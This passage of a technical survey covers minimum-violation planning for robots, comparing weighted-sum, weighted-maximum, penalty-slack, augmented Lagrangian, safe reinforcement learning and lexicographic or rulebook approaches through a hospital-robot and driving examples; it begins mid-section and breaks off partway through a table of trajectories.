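Plan A now has the lowest total. All the plans tie on their largest violation, because each is the worst on some rule, and breaking the tie by the next largest violation also selects plan A. Normalising has changed the choice under both objectives to the plan with the most extreme speeding.

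Adding a plan that nobody would choose can also change which of the other plans has the lowest total. For example, if a new plan scores 10 on every rule, all the divisors become 10, the scores return to their original proportions, and plan C has the lowest total again. Fixed divisors, such as a vehicle's top speed, avoid this problem.

### Trade-offs that no weighted total can reach

A designer who dislikes the resulting plan may adjust the weights and try again, but with a weighted total, some efficient plans will never appear, whatever the weights.

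Take a robot with two rules, on distance from people and on speed, and three plans. Plan D keeps its distance but speeds badly, with violations (0, 10). Plan F does the reverse, with (10, 0). Plan E is a compromise, with (6, 6). All three are efficient. Give the first rule weight $w$ and the second $1 - w$. The weighted totals are:

$$T(D) = 10(1-w) \qquad T(E) = 6 \qquad T(F) = 10w$$

Either $w$ or $1 - w$ is at most one half, so plan D or plan F always has a weighted violation of 5 or less. Plan E, the compromise, always has a weighted violation of 6, so the planner never chooses it. As the designer raises $w$ past one half, the planner switches directly from F to D.

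On a graph with one violation on each axis, plans with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line. Minimising the total means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches the last available plan. The line can stop at D or F but not at E, which lies behind the segment joining them, in a dent that makes the set of achievable violations non-convex. *ParetoChat* (2026) credits the weighted sum to Zadeh (1963) and calls efficient points "supported" if some weighting can reach them and "unsupported" otherwise.

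Motion planning produces dents easily. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but averaging the two trajectories gives a collision.

The weighted maximum does reach plan E. With equal weights of one half, D and F score 5 and E scores 3, and E still scores lower than both for any $w$ between 0.375 and 0.625. In general, the weighted maximum reaches any efficient plan whose violations are all positive if each weight is 1 divided by the plan's violation of that rule. The plan then scores 1, and any other plan that scores 1 or less must do at least as well on every rule. Because the plan is efficient, only a plan with identical violations can do that. For a rule that the plan satisfies, a sufficiently large weight works, provided there are finitely many plans.

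*SURF* (2026) tested both methods on two curved, non-convex fronts. The weighted sum with evenly spaced weights found only the two endpoints of each front, while the weighted maximum found 16 distinct points on each. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) reports the same contrast for optimal control, the mathematics behind much trajectory planning. Solving the weighted Chebyshev problem for all weights yields every efficient solution, while the weighted sum misses the non-convex parts of the front.

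How much this matters depends on why the designer chose to minimise the total. A designer who believes in a fixed exchange rate between violations loses nothing, because E is not the best plan at any exchange rate. Tossing a coin between D and F would even give average violations of (5, 5), which is better than E on both rules. But every trip would then include a violation of 10, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a robot whose violations never exceed 6. For a designer who adjusts the weights to find an acceptable compromise, it is a real defect that no weights select plans like E.

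A weighted total may also select a plan only under weights that no one would use in practice. In the original hospital example, it favours plan B only if a unit of violation of the rule on distance from people weighs less than a twelfth as much as a unit of speeding, and no hospital would choose those weights. Minimising the largest violation selects plan B with equal weights.

The weighted maximum also has practical drawbacks. It usually measures each objective from an ideal point, the best value that objective could reach alone, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that this information is not readily available in reinforcement learning. For rules, the obvious reference is zero violation. If a rule cannot reach zero even alone, subtracting its lowest achievable violation removes the unavoidable 8 from the earlier example, but the planner must first find that lowest value. The maximum also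 has the same sharp corners as the minimum in STL robustness. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *GraphAllocBench*, a smoothed version worked most reliably when the front was highly non-convex.

Designers can also combine the methods. Halder and colleagues describe an earlier planner that sorts rules into ranked classes and uses a weighted maximum within each class.

### The fewest obstacles to remove

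Counting has its own literature in robotics, where the rules are obstacles that the robot must not touch. Hauser (2013), in *The Minimum Constraint Removal Problem with Three Robotics Applications*, introduced the problem of finding the fewest obstacles whose removal would open a path from start to goal. If $O$ is the set of obstacles, the planner solves

$$\min_{S \subseteq O} |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{some path avoids every obstacle in } O \setminus S$$

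Counting obstacles suits this problem because somebody has to move a chair whether the path clips its leg or runs through the seat. One of Hauser's applications is explaining failure to people. For example, a robot that cannot reach an item on a shelf can name the two boxes in its way. *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* adds obstacles that the robot can cross for a penalty, such as rough ground or a door it can open.

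The problem resembles a search for the shortest path, with path length measured by the number of obstacles crossed, except that an obstacle counts only the first time the path meets it. An ordinary shortest-path search keeps only the shortest route to each point, so here it can discard a route that belongs to the best overall path. *Graph-Based Heuristics for Minimum Constraint Removal in Cluttered Robot Motion Planning* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2026) gives an example with a junction halfway along. The route to the junction with the fewest obstacles crosses 3 and 4, and the best route onward crosses 1, 2 and 3, so the whole trip requires removing four obstacles. A different route to the junction crosses only obstacles that the robot will have to cross later anyway, which reduces the total to three.

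Hauser proved the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* proves that the problem stays NP-hard even in the plane with convex polygonal obstacles, and *Improved Results for Minimum Constraint Removal* (Eiben, Gemmell and colleagues, 2018) proves the same for axis-aligned rectangles. The latter paper also shows that, under a standard conjecture, the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the number of obstacles, so large improvements on trying every subset are unlikely. The difficulty comes from overlap between obstacles. *Revisiting the Minimum Constraint Removal Problem in Mobile Robotics* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2023) explains that an ordinary shortest-path search is enough if the obstacles are disjoint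 and have no holes.

Approximate answers are easier to get in the plane. *A Constant Factor Approximation for Navigating Through Connected Obstacles in the Plane* (Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that never removes more than a constant multiple of the minimum, if each obstacle is a single connected piece. The paper does not calculate the constant, and a guarantee better than twice the minimum is impossible if another widely used conjecture holds. Exact answers are also practical when few removals are enough. *Point Separation and Obstacle Removal by Finding and Hitting Odd Cycles* (Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that decides whether $q$ removals are enough in time proportional to $2.3146^q$ multiplied by a polynomial in the number of obstacles. The exponential factor is about 4,400 for ten removals and 19 million for twenty.

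Rules of behaviour are harder to handle as obstacles than furniture is. A rule against entering marked areas may cover a dozen separate patches of floor, and once the robot has entered one patch, entering the others adds nothing to the count. A speed limit forbids a region in a space that includes the robot's speed as well as its position. The constant-factor guarantee does not cover these cases. Kumar and colleagues show, again assuming a conjecture, that even rough approximation is hard in the worst case for disconnected obstacles in the plane and for connected ones in higher dimensions. Testing every subset of rules is still practical when the list is short, as it often is. Three rules have only eight subsets, but the 19 driving rules in the *ScenicRules* benchmark have 524,288, each of which could require its own path search.

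If each step of a plan adds a known amount to the violations, minimising the weighted total is an ordinary shortest-path problem, but minimising the larger of two accumulated violations is NP-hard. For example, a robot might have to add a given number to its violation of either rule 1 or rule 2 at each of a series of junctions. To keep the larger violation as small as possible, it must split the numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

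For larger instances of obstacle removal, engineers use heuristics. One that Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2026 matched the exact answer on three of six benchmarks and selected at most 31.25% more obstacles than necessary on the others. It ran 3.4 to 33.7 times as fast as exact search but has no worst-case guarantee. When a robot arm had to reach an object in clutter, the heuristic selected two objects to move, compared with seven for a greedy search, and cut total planning time from about 85 seconds to 31.

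Their formulation counts each removal equally, whether the obstacle is a paper cup or a full bookcase. Hauser (2013), in *Minimum Constraint Displacement Motion Planning*, instead looked for the path that requires the least displacement of the obstacles. His planner handled problems with up to a hundred obstacles, and it can choose to nudge three chairs aside rather than drag one bookcase across the room.

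## Slack variables and penalty weights

Comparing plans A, B and C is easy because there are only three of them. A real planner usually searches a continuous range of trajectories with a numerical solver, and the solver needs a problem that has a solution. Engineers provide one by adding a slack variable to each constraint, a non-negative amount by which the plan may exceed it, and charging for the slack in the objective. If rule $i$ has the form $g_i(p) \le 0$, the relaxed program is

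$$\min_{p,\,s} \ J(p) + \rho\,\phi(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(p) \le s_i, \quad s_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every rule } i$$

Here $J$ is the task cost, $s_i$ is the slack on rule $i$, and $\rho$ is the penalty weight, which sets the price of violation in units of task cost. Every plan is now admissible, because a large enough slack satisfies any constraint. The function $\phi$ usually takes one of three forms:

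- The linear penalty is $\sum_i w_i s_i$, the total violation.
- The quadratic penalty is $\sum_i w_i s_i^2$.
- The largest-slack penalty is $\max_i w_i s_i$, the maximum violation.

The objective now includes the task cost as well as the violations. A planner can therefore break a rule to do the task better, even when it could have satisfied every rule.

### Violations the planner could have avoided

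Let $x$ be the speed of the hospital robot in km/h. The best speed for the delivery schedule is 3 km/h, so the task objective is to minimize $(x-3)^2$. The only rule is a speed limit of 1 km/h, or $x \le 1$. The robot can easily keep this rule, and the best compliant speed is exactly 1 km/h.

With a linear penalty, the planner minimises $(x-3)^2 + \rho \max(0, x-1)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = 3 - \rho/2$ as long as the result is above 1. With a quadratic penalty, it minimises $(x-3)^2 + \rho \max(0, x-1)^2$, which gives $x = (3+\rho)/(1+\rho)$.

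| Penalty weight | Speed under linear penalty | Speed under quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.02 |

With a linear weight of 2, the robot drives at twice the limit even though it could comply. The solver reports success, and its output does not distinguish this violation from an unavoidable one. A minimum-violation planner, in the sense used so far, returns a compliant plan whenever one exists, so a planner with too low a weight does not qualify.

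The critical weight is 4 because that is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable task cost falls as the limit is loosened. With a limit of $b$, the best cost is $(b-3)^2$, which at $b = 1$ falls at a rate of 4 per km/h. If the penalty weight is below 4, going slightly over the limit reduces the task cost by more than it adds in penalty.

The quadratic penalty never restores full compliance, however high its weight. Its slope is zero at the limit, so a tiny excess adds almost no penalty but reduces the task cost at a rate of 4 per km/h. At a weight of 9, the robot settles at 1.2 km/h, where the penalty rises as fast as the task cost falls, at 3.6 per km/h. Reducing the excess to 0.01 km/h would require a weight of 199.

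### When a penalty is exact

A penalty is exact if the relaxed program has the same solution as the original one whenever the original has a solution. *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. For the linear penalty with equal weights, the exactness theorem requires $\rho$ to be greater than the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution of the original problem.

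The proof is short for convex problems, in which the task cost and the constraint functions are convex. Let $p^*$ be the best compliant plan, $\lambda_i \ge 0$ the multipliers and $v_i(p) = \max(0, g_i(p))$ the violations. For any plan $p$,

$$J(p) + \rho \sum_i v_i(p) \ \ge\ J(p) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(p) \ \ge\ J(p^*)$$

The first inequality holds because $v_i$ is at least $g_i$ and $\rho$ is at least $\lambda_i$. The second holds by a basic property of multipliers, which is that no plan can bring the task cost plus the constraints weighted by $\lambda_i$ below $p^*$. If $\rho$ is greater than every $\lambda_i$, the first inequality is strict for any plan that breaks a rule, so the penalized objective of every such plan is above $p^*$. If $\rho$ only equals the largest multiplier, a plan that breaks a rule may tie with $p^*$. The robot has no such tie at a weight of 4, because its task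 cost is strictly convex.

The largest-slack penalty can also be exact, but its weight must exceed the sum of the multipliers. Suppose three rules have multipliers of 4, 3 and 1. Loosening all three by the same small amount reduces the task cost at a rate of 8, while the largest slack grows at a rate of 1. A weight of 5 is enough for the linear penalty here, but the largest-slack penalty needs a weight above 8.

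A fixed weight is hard to choose in practice because the multiplier depends on the situation. Suppose the designer sets a linear weight of 5, which keeps the robot at 1 km/h on a normal day. When the robot is running late, the task cost becomes $(x-5)^2$, which is lowest at 5 km/h. The multiplier rises to 8, above the weight of 5, and the robot drives at 2.5 km/h. The weight therefore fails to enforce the limit when the task is urgent, which is when the limit is most needed.

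### Slacks in model predictive control

This matters most in model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and then replans from the resulting state. Each replanning is a new optimisation problem with new multipliers. A gust of wind or an error in the model can also push the system into a state from which no compliant plan exists. *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC* (Wu and Braatz, 2024) points out that the solver then returns nothing, which leaves the system without feedback control, just as a late answer would.

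Afonso and Galvão, in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, distinguish physical limits, such as a valve's maximum opening of 100%, from operating limits that a plant operator may relax. Wu and Braatz warn that using a single weight for all constraints can produce a plan that keeps the operating limits but exceeds the physical ones, so they give each constraint its own weight, with larger weights on the physical limits. Giving physical limits no slack is safer where the solver allows it, because then no choice of weight can produce an impossible command.

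*Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) addressed the unknown multiplier. Wu and Braatz say the method calculates a lower bound for the weight by solving a sequence of linear programs over a bounded set of states. They find this complicated and suggest tuning the weight like any other cost weight, particularly when the controller updates its model as it runs. But tuning only shows that the weight was high enough in the situations the engineer tried.

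Choosing a very large weight has drawbacks too. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* uses an example to show that a large linear term can be detrimental. One reason to expect problems is that the weight also applies when violations are unavoidable. At a weight of 1,000, a planner will accept up to 10 units of extra task cost to reduce an unavoidable excess by 0.01 km/h.

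The linear penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes it exact but is awkward for many solvers. Slack variables remove the corner, because the charge is then an ordinary linear term with two inequalities per constraint. Wu and Braatz go further and rewrite the whole problem in terms of the multipliers, where the only constraints left are

$$0 \le \lambda_i \le \rho_i$$

A linear penalty weight caps the rule's multiplier. The solution is unchanged if the true multiplier is below the cap, but if it is above, the multiplier stops at the cap and the planner breaks the rule. The rewritten problem can also be solved with an algorithm whose number of iterations depends only on the number of constraints and the required accuracy. With 100 constraints and a tolerance of one in a million, the formula gives about 330 iterations, so an engineer can check in advance that the controller will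 finish in time.

Some engineers handle infeasibility by minimizing how long a violation lasts instead of penalizing its size. Afonso and Galvão describe 1999 work by Scokaert and Rawlings that compares this minimal-time approach with soft constraints. The minimal-time controller finds the earliest moment from which it can satisfy all the state constraints and ignores them until then, so the violation in the meantime can be large. In Afonso and Galvão's own simulation, a frictionless vehicle with limits on speed and acceleration starts at position 1.5, outside its permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5. The minimal-time controller satisfied all the constraints sooner than a controller with quadratic penalties of 10 on position and 20 on speed. Lowering the penalty weights moved the vehicle's path closer to the one it would have followed with no constraints on position or speed.

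Some systems initially respond in the wrong direction. For example, an aircraft can dip briefly when its pilot pulls up. For such systems, Hovd and Braatz (2004) report in *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* that performance improves when the weights vary over the planning horizon. Designers also group slack variables into tiers with very different weights to imitate a ranking of driving rules, or add slack variables to constraints sampled from a set of possible constraints.

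### Finding the smallest relaxation first

One way to avoid the problems caused by trading violations against task cost is to optimise them separately. Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems*, note that the slack weights determine which constraint is relaxed, and that choosing them gets harder as the number of slacks grows. Their controller first ignores the task and solves for the smallest relaxation of the adjustable constraints that lets the vehicle satisfy the hard ones, such as avoiding collisions. It then fixes that relaxation and minimises the task cost.

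For the robot's speed limit, the first problem returns a slack of zero and the second returns 1 km/h. These results hold whether the schedule favours 3 or 30 km/h, and the designer does not have to estimate a multiplier. Weights still matter in the first problem when several constraints could be violated, but they now compare one violation with another, as the designer intended.

This method requires solving a second optimisation problem at every step, which may take too long. Quan and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the relaxation that the first problem computes. A predicted relaxation that is too small could leave the second problem without a solution, while one that is too large again permits avoidable violations. They assume a uniform bound on the network's error. In their automated-driving simulations, the controller satisfied the collision-avoidance constraints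 when the surroundings behaved in ways it had not predicted.

Afonso and Galvão describe a 2001 scheme by Vada and colleagues that computes slack weights in advance so that a single linear program relaxes the constraints in the required order. In explicit MPC, which computes the whole control law before the system runs, Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) apply a linear penalty to constraints the user has chosen to relax.

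### When two rules conflict

Now suppose a second rule requires the robot to drive at 3 km/h or more so that it reaches the ward on time. The limit of 1 km/h still applies, so no speed satisfies both rules. At any speed between 1 and 3, the robot breaks the first rule by $x - 1$ and the second by $3 - x$. If the planner minimises violation alone, the three penalties give these speeds:

| Penalty | Equal weights | First rule's weight doubled |
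|---|---|---|
| Linear | anywhere from 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 5/3 |
| Largest slack | 2 | 5/3 |

The linear penalty is constant because the two violations always add up to 2. The task cost therefore determines the speed, and with a cost of $(x-3)^2$ the robot drives at 3 km/h. It fully satisfies the schedule rule but exceeds the speed limit by 2 km/h, although the designer gave the two rules equal weight. With a task cost that has its minimum at 1.5 km/h, the robot would have broken both rules.

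Doubling the first rule's weight breaks the tie. Each extra km/h now adds $2\rho$ to the penalty for the first rule and removes $\rho$ from the penalty for the second, so the total penalty rises by $\rho$. The robot drives at 1 km/h if $\rho$ is at least 4, for the same reason as in the example with one rule. A much smaller difference between the weights has the same effect if $\rho$ is large enough. If the first rule's weight is only 1% higher than the second's, setting $\rho$ to 400 lowers the robot's speed from 3 km/h to 1 km/h.

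With the quadratic penalty, the answer changes more gradually as the weights change. The two rules balance where $w_1(x-1) = w_2(3-x)$, so equal weights give 2 and doubling the first gives 5/3. The task cost raises the answer slightly at any finite $\rho$ (to about 2.05 with equal weights and $\rho = 9$). The largest-slack penalty has a corner at the balance point, so it gives exactly 2 for any $\rho$ of 2 or more. The two penalties give about the same answer here only because two rules directly oppose each other. If the designer wrote the speed limit twice, the quadratic answer would move to 5/3, while the largest-slack answer would stay at 2.

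A compromise between two limits makes sense if small violations are nearly harmless, as when both limits include a safety margin, but less sense if 2 km/h is both too fast for the patients and too slow for the delivery. A planner with a linear penalty tends to break few rules and satisfy the rest exactly, which also makes its violations easier to explain.

Designers can combine a linear and a quadratic term. Afonso and Galvão explain that the linear term makes the relaxation exact, while the quadratic term gives the solver a well-posed problem. With a linear weight of 5 and a quadratic weight of 9, the robot drives at exactly 1 km/h when the speed limit is the only rule. When the rules conflict, the linear term is constant between 1 and 3 km/h, so the quadratic term determines the speed, which is about 2.05 km/h.

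### Multipliers that never settle

Instead of fixing the weights in advance, an algorithm can adjust them as it goes. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* presents the augmented Lagrangian method, also called the method of multipliers, as another kind of exact penalty approach. Each round has two steps. The algorithm first minimises

$$J(x) + \frac{1}{2r} \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + r\,g_i(x)\right)^2$$

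with the current multipliers $\lambda_i$ and a positive constant $r$. It then replaces each $\lambda_i$ with $\max(0,\ \lambda_i + r\,g_i(x))$, which raises the price of any rule that the latest solution broke. On the feasible example, the multiplier settles at 4 and the speed at 1, without any need for an infinite weight.

On the conflicting rules, the prices can never settle, because at least one rule is always broken. Starting from multipliers of zero with $r = 1$ and the task cost $(x-3)^2$, the algorithm proceeds like this:

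| Round | Speed | Violations (limit, schedule) | Multipliers after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.25, 0.75 | 2.75, 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 1.125, 0.875 | 3.875, 2.125 |
| 4 | 2.0625 | 1.0625, 0.9375 | 4.9375, 3.0625 |
| 10 | 2.001 | 1.001, 0.999 | 10.999, 9.001 |

The speed approaches 2 km/h, while both multipliers grow by about 1 per round indefinitely. But their difference converges to 2, the net penalty weight needed to hold the robot at 2 km/h against a schedule that favours 3 km/h.

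Dai and Zhang (2021), in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*, prove that this pattern is general. They define a shift as the amount by which the constraints have to move to make a problem solvable, and they look for the shift with the smallest Euclidean length. On an infeasible convex problem, the algorithm's shifts never get longer and converge to the smallest one. The multipliers diverge because every round changes them by at least $r$ times the nonzero length of that smallest shift. The result requires, among other conditions, that the problem with the smallest shift has a finite optimal value and its own multipliers. It extends earlier work by Chiche and Gilbert on convex quadratic problems.

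Diverging multipliers therefore indicate that the problem is infeasible, not that the computation has failed. Many earlier algorithms for infeasible problems reduced only the violation. The augmented Lagrangian method approximates the plan with the lowest task cost among those with the least violation, which is close to the goal of minimum-violation planning.

However, the method measures violation by Euclidean length, so it reaches the same compromise as a quadratic penalty, and that compromise depends on the units of each constraint. If the designer writes the speed limit as $2(x-1) \le 0$, which permits the same speeds, the robot ends up at 1.4 km/h instead of 2, and the growing multipliers do not correct for this.

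The method also does not allow one rule to take precedence. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (Yamakawa, Yamanaka and Yamashita, 2026) extends it to two priority levels. The extended method seeks the shift that minimises violation of the higher-priority constraints and, among the shifts that achieve that minimum, minimises violation of the others. If the speed limit has priority, the robot should drive at 1 km/h and miss the schedule by 2. The algorithm approaches this target by solving an extra problem that minimises $\sigma_1 \lVert s_1 \rVert^2/2 + \sigma_2 \lVert s_2 \rVert^2/2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shifts for the two levels. The robot then exceeds the speed limit by $2/(1 + \sigma_1/\sigma_2)$, which shrinks towards zero as $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ grows. Yamakawa and colleagues prove convergence for convex problems under further assumptions.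 In their numerical experiments, the solutions respected the priorities whether or not the constraints could all be satisfied.

### Safe reinforcement learning when the limit is out of reach

The multiplier in safe reinforcement learning grows in a similar way. After each batch of experience, the learner applies an update such as

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)\right)$$

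where $\alpha$ is a step size and, as before, $d$ is the limit on the policy's cost $J_C(\pi)$. Suppose the limit is 10, but no policy can achieve a cost below 12. With a step size of 0.05, $\lambda$ rises by at least 0.1 per update and passes 1,000 within 10,000 updates.

Dai and Zhang's theorem is only partly reassuring here. One can write a small decision problem with a known model as a linear program over how often each state and action occurs. That program is convex, so the theorem covers an augmented Lagrangian method that solves each step exactly. A neural network trained on sampled experience does not meet these conditions. Even if training reaches the lowest possible cost, the learner may be unable to tell which of the policies that achieve it have higher returns. At a multiplier of 1,000, an error of 0.01 in the estimated cost changes the objective as much as 10 units of return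 would. Dividing the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$ keeps the numbers small, but the return still has very little influence.

The multiplier also falls slowly. If the environment changes and a cost of 8 becomes achievable, $\lambda$ drops by at most 0.1 per update. A robot trained while traffic made the limit impossible to meet would behave far too cautiously for roughly another 10,000 updates.

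The simplest repair is to cap the multiplier at some value $\rho$. The problem then becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_{0 \le \lambda \le \rho} \left[ J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right) \right] = \max_\pi \left[ J(\pi) - \rho \max\left(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\right) \right]$$

because the inner minimum picks $\lambda = \rho$ when the policy exceeds the limit and $\lambda = 0$ when it is strictly below it. The right-hand side is a linear penalty, so capping has the same effect as in the formulation by Wu and Braatz. The objective stays finite when the limit is out of reach. But if the cap is lower than the multiplier the limit really needs, the learned policy will break a limit it could have kept. An engineer who sees the multiplier sitting at its cap cannot tell from that alone whether the limit is impossible or the cap is too low. Training a second policy only to minimise cost would help to settle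 the question.

Resilient constrained reinforcement learning relaxes the limit deliberately. The learner chooses an amount $u$ to add to the limit, together with the policy, and pays a relaxation cost $h(u)$:

$$\max_{\pi,\ u \ge 0} \ J(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d + u$$

At an optimum with $u > 0$, the slope of $h$ at $u$ equals the multiplier, so the learner loosens the limit until further loosening would increase $h$ by more than it increases the return. This is a slack program, and choosing $h$ has the same consequences as choosing the slack penalty. With $h(u) = c\,u^2/2$, the multiplier is $c\,u$, which stays finite when the limit cannot be met. However, the slope at zero is zero, so the learner relaxes even an achievable limit whenever keeping it reduces the return. That may be acceptable for a budget that the designer guessed, such as one on energy use,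 but not for a limit on collisions. Adding a linear term $\kappa u$ with $\kappa > 0$ keeps the limit in place until its multiplier exceeds $\kappa$.

A single multiplier causes another problem when the constraint is infeasible from only some states. Suppose 5% of training episodes begin with the robot heading into an unavoidable collision, and the constraint allows an average of at most 0.02 collisions per episode. No policy can achieve an average below 0.05, so the multiplier grows without bound. The same multiplier applies to the other 95% of episodes, where the robot may stop making deliveries to avoid a tiny chance of a collision.

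Alternatively, the learner can estimate from which states it can still comply, maximise return subject to the limit in those states, and minimise violation in the rest. A car travelling at 20 m/s that is 30 metres from a barrier and can brake at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid the collision, but full braking reduces the impact speed to about 6 m/s. If the learner wrongly decides that it cannot comply from a state, it minimises violation there and may still comply, though it loses some return. Wrongly deciding that it can comply is worse, because the learner then faces a constraint it cannot satisfy, and a multiplier attached to that state will grow without bound.

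## Priorities between rules

Under a weighted total, enough trivial breaches can outweigh a grave one. A designer who finds that unacceptable can rank the rules instead. In a lexicographic order, the planner compares plans on the highest-priority rule first, and a lower-priority rule counts only if all the rules above it are tied. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. With the rules numbered from highest priority to lowest, plan $p$ beats plan $q$ if, for some rule $i$,

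$$v_i(p) < v_i(q) \quad \text{and} \quad v_j(p) = v_j(q) \ \text{ for every } j < i$$

Suppose the hospital ranks distance from people first, the marked area second and the speed limit third. The planner first eliminates plan B, which scores 3 on distance while plans A and C score 0. It then picks A over C without comparing their speed violations, because A scores 0 on the marked area and C scores 4. If the hospital reverses the order, plan C wins on the speed limit alone. Of the six possible orders, three lead to A and three to C. None leads to B, because the winner must have the smallest violation of the top rule, and B doesn't have the smallest violation of any rule.

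A lexicographic order needs no common scale, because the planner never weighs metres against seconds. The designer can therefore change the units of one rule, or square its scores, without affecting the choice. Writing rule 2 twice, once for the robot's wheels and once for its body, also has no effect if both copies get the same score and are adjacent in the ranking.

The drawback is that no amount of harm under a lower-priority rule can outweigh a difference under a higher-priority one. Under the order 1, 2, 3, the planner would choose plan A however high its speeding score, just as it would if it counted broken rules. If the floor marking is left over from building work, it doesn't represent a real rule, and the robot speeds unnecessarily.

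### Solving one level at a time

The usual way to find the best plan, called the preemptive method, is to solve one problem per rule in order of priority:

$$v_i^* = \min_p \ v_i(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_j(p) = v_j^* \ \text{ for every } j < i$$

In the hospital example, the lowest achievable violation of rule 1 is 0, which leaves plans A and C. Minimising the violation of rule 2 among those two leaves only A, so rule 3 does not affect the choice. A priority level can also contain several constraints, as in the two-level method of Yamakawa and colleagues.

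Twelve ranked rules require twelve optimisations, each constrained by the results of all the earlier ones. A numerical solver finds each $v_j^*$ only approximately. If the computed value is slightly too low, no plan can achieve it, and the next optimisation has no solution.

A shortest-path search on a graph can avoid solving a sequence of problems by comparing lists of path costs lexicographically. Halder and colleagues point out that this works only if costs add up along the path, which rules out STL robustness.

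### Rulebooks and incomparable plans

With a strict order, the designer must rank every pair of rules, even those with no obvious ranking. Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks to avoid this. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking, formally a preorder, so two rules may rank equally or have no ranking relative to each other. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more severely, it violates some higher-priority rule less severely.

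Suppose the hospital ranks distance from people above the other two rules but doesn't rank those two against each other. Plans A and C both beat plan B because they do better on distance, the highest-ranked rule. Neither A nor C does better than the other on distance. A is worse on speed and C is worse on the marked area, so the two plans are incomparable under the rulebook.

Incomparable plans are not necessarily equally good. If plans A and C were equally good, a slight improvement to C would make it the winner, but reducing its marked-area violation from 4 to 3.9 leaves the two incomparable. The planner therefore needs another way to choose between them. Manas and colleagues describe how Xiao and colleagues put every rule into one of several fully ordered classes, which lets the planner merge the violations within each class into one number. If rules 2 and 3 share a class, adding their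 violations favours plan C (6, against 7 for plan A), and so does taking the larger violation (4 against 7). Counting broken rules instead favours plan A (1, against 2 for plan C). Even with the classes ranked, the designer still has to choose how to combine violations within each one.

Even a partial ranking is a lot of work when the list is long. Chang and colleagues put the number of possible orders for their 19 driving rules above $10^{35}$. They simplify the task by ranking groups of rules, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance, progress and passenger comfort. A user can then adapt the ranking by moving a whole group. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road compliance, so that it can drive against traffic. For a car with weak brakes, the rules about keeping extra distance become more important.

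### Near-ties

Strict priority order has a serious defect when violations vary continuously. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans with violations (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). Strict order ranks the first plan higher because it violates the higher-priority rule by 0.001 less, even though it violates the lower-priority rule by fifty times as much. A difference of 0.001 could easily come from rounding or sensor noise.

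Plans that satisfy the top rule don't have this problem, because they all tie at exactly zero violation, as plans A and C do on distance from people. The problem appears when every plan breaks the top rule to some extent. Exact ties are then rare, so the lower-priority rules hardly ever count. This is also when choosing sensibly among violations matters most.

Treating two violations as tied when they differ by less than some tolerance, say 0.01, can produce a cycle. Suppose three plans have violations (3.000, 3), (3.008, 2) and (3.016, 1), with the top rule listed first. The second plan ties with the first on the top rule and beats it on the other. The third plan beats the second in the same way. But the first plan beats the third, because 3.000 and 3.016 differ by more than the tolerance, so no plan is best.

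### Packing the violations into one integer

Halder and colleagues avoid cycles by sorting each rule's violations into fixed levels before comparing them. Level 0 contains only compliant plans, and the designer chooses the thresholds between the other levels. For a speed limit, driving 0.5 and 1 km/h over might share a level, while driving 10 km/h over belongs in a much higher one.

Fixed levels also allow the planner to replace the list of violations with a single number. If rule $i$ has levels from 0 to $m_i$, it takes $b_i = \lceil \log_2(m_i+1) \rceil$ binary digits to write its level. The planner writes the levels side by side, with the highest-priority rule on the left, and reads the result as one integer:

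$$s(p) = \sum_i \tilde v_i(p)\, 2^{B_i}, \qquad B_i = \sum_{j>i} b_j$$

Here $\tilde v_i(p)$ is the level of plan $p$ on rule $i$. Multiplying it by $2^{B_i}$ (bit-shifting) moves its binary digits to the left of those for all lower-priority rules. An ordinary solver can then minimise $s$.

Their main example is again the car that has to pass a broken-down vehicle. The rules, in order of priority, are to avoid collisions (levels 0 and 1), to make progress (0 to 6) and to stay in lane (0 to 3), which take one, three and two binary digits. These are the five trajectories:

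| Trajectory | Outcome | Collision, progress, lane | Binary | Integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | passes and returns to the lane | (0, 1, 1) | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| a | passes but does not return | (0, 1, 2) | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| c | gets furthest but does not return | (0, 1, 3) | 0 001 11 | 7 |
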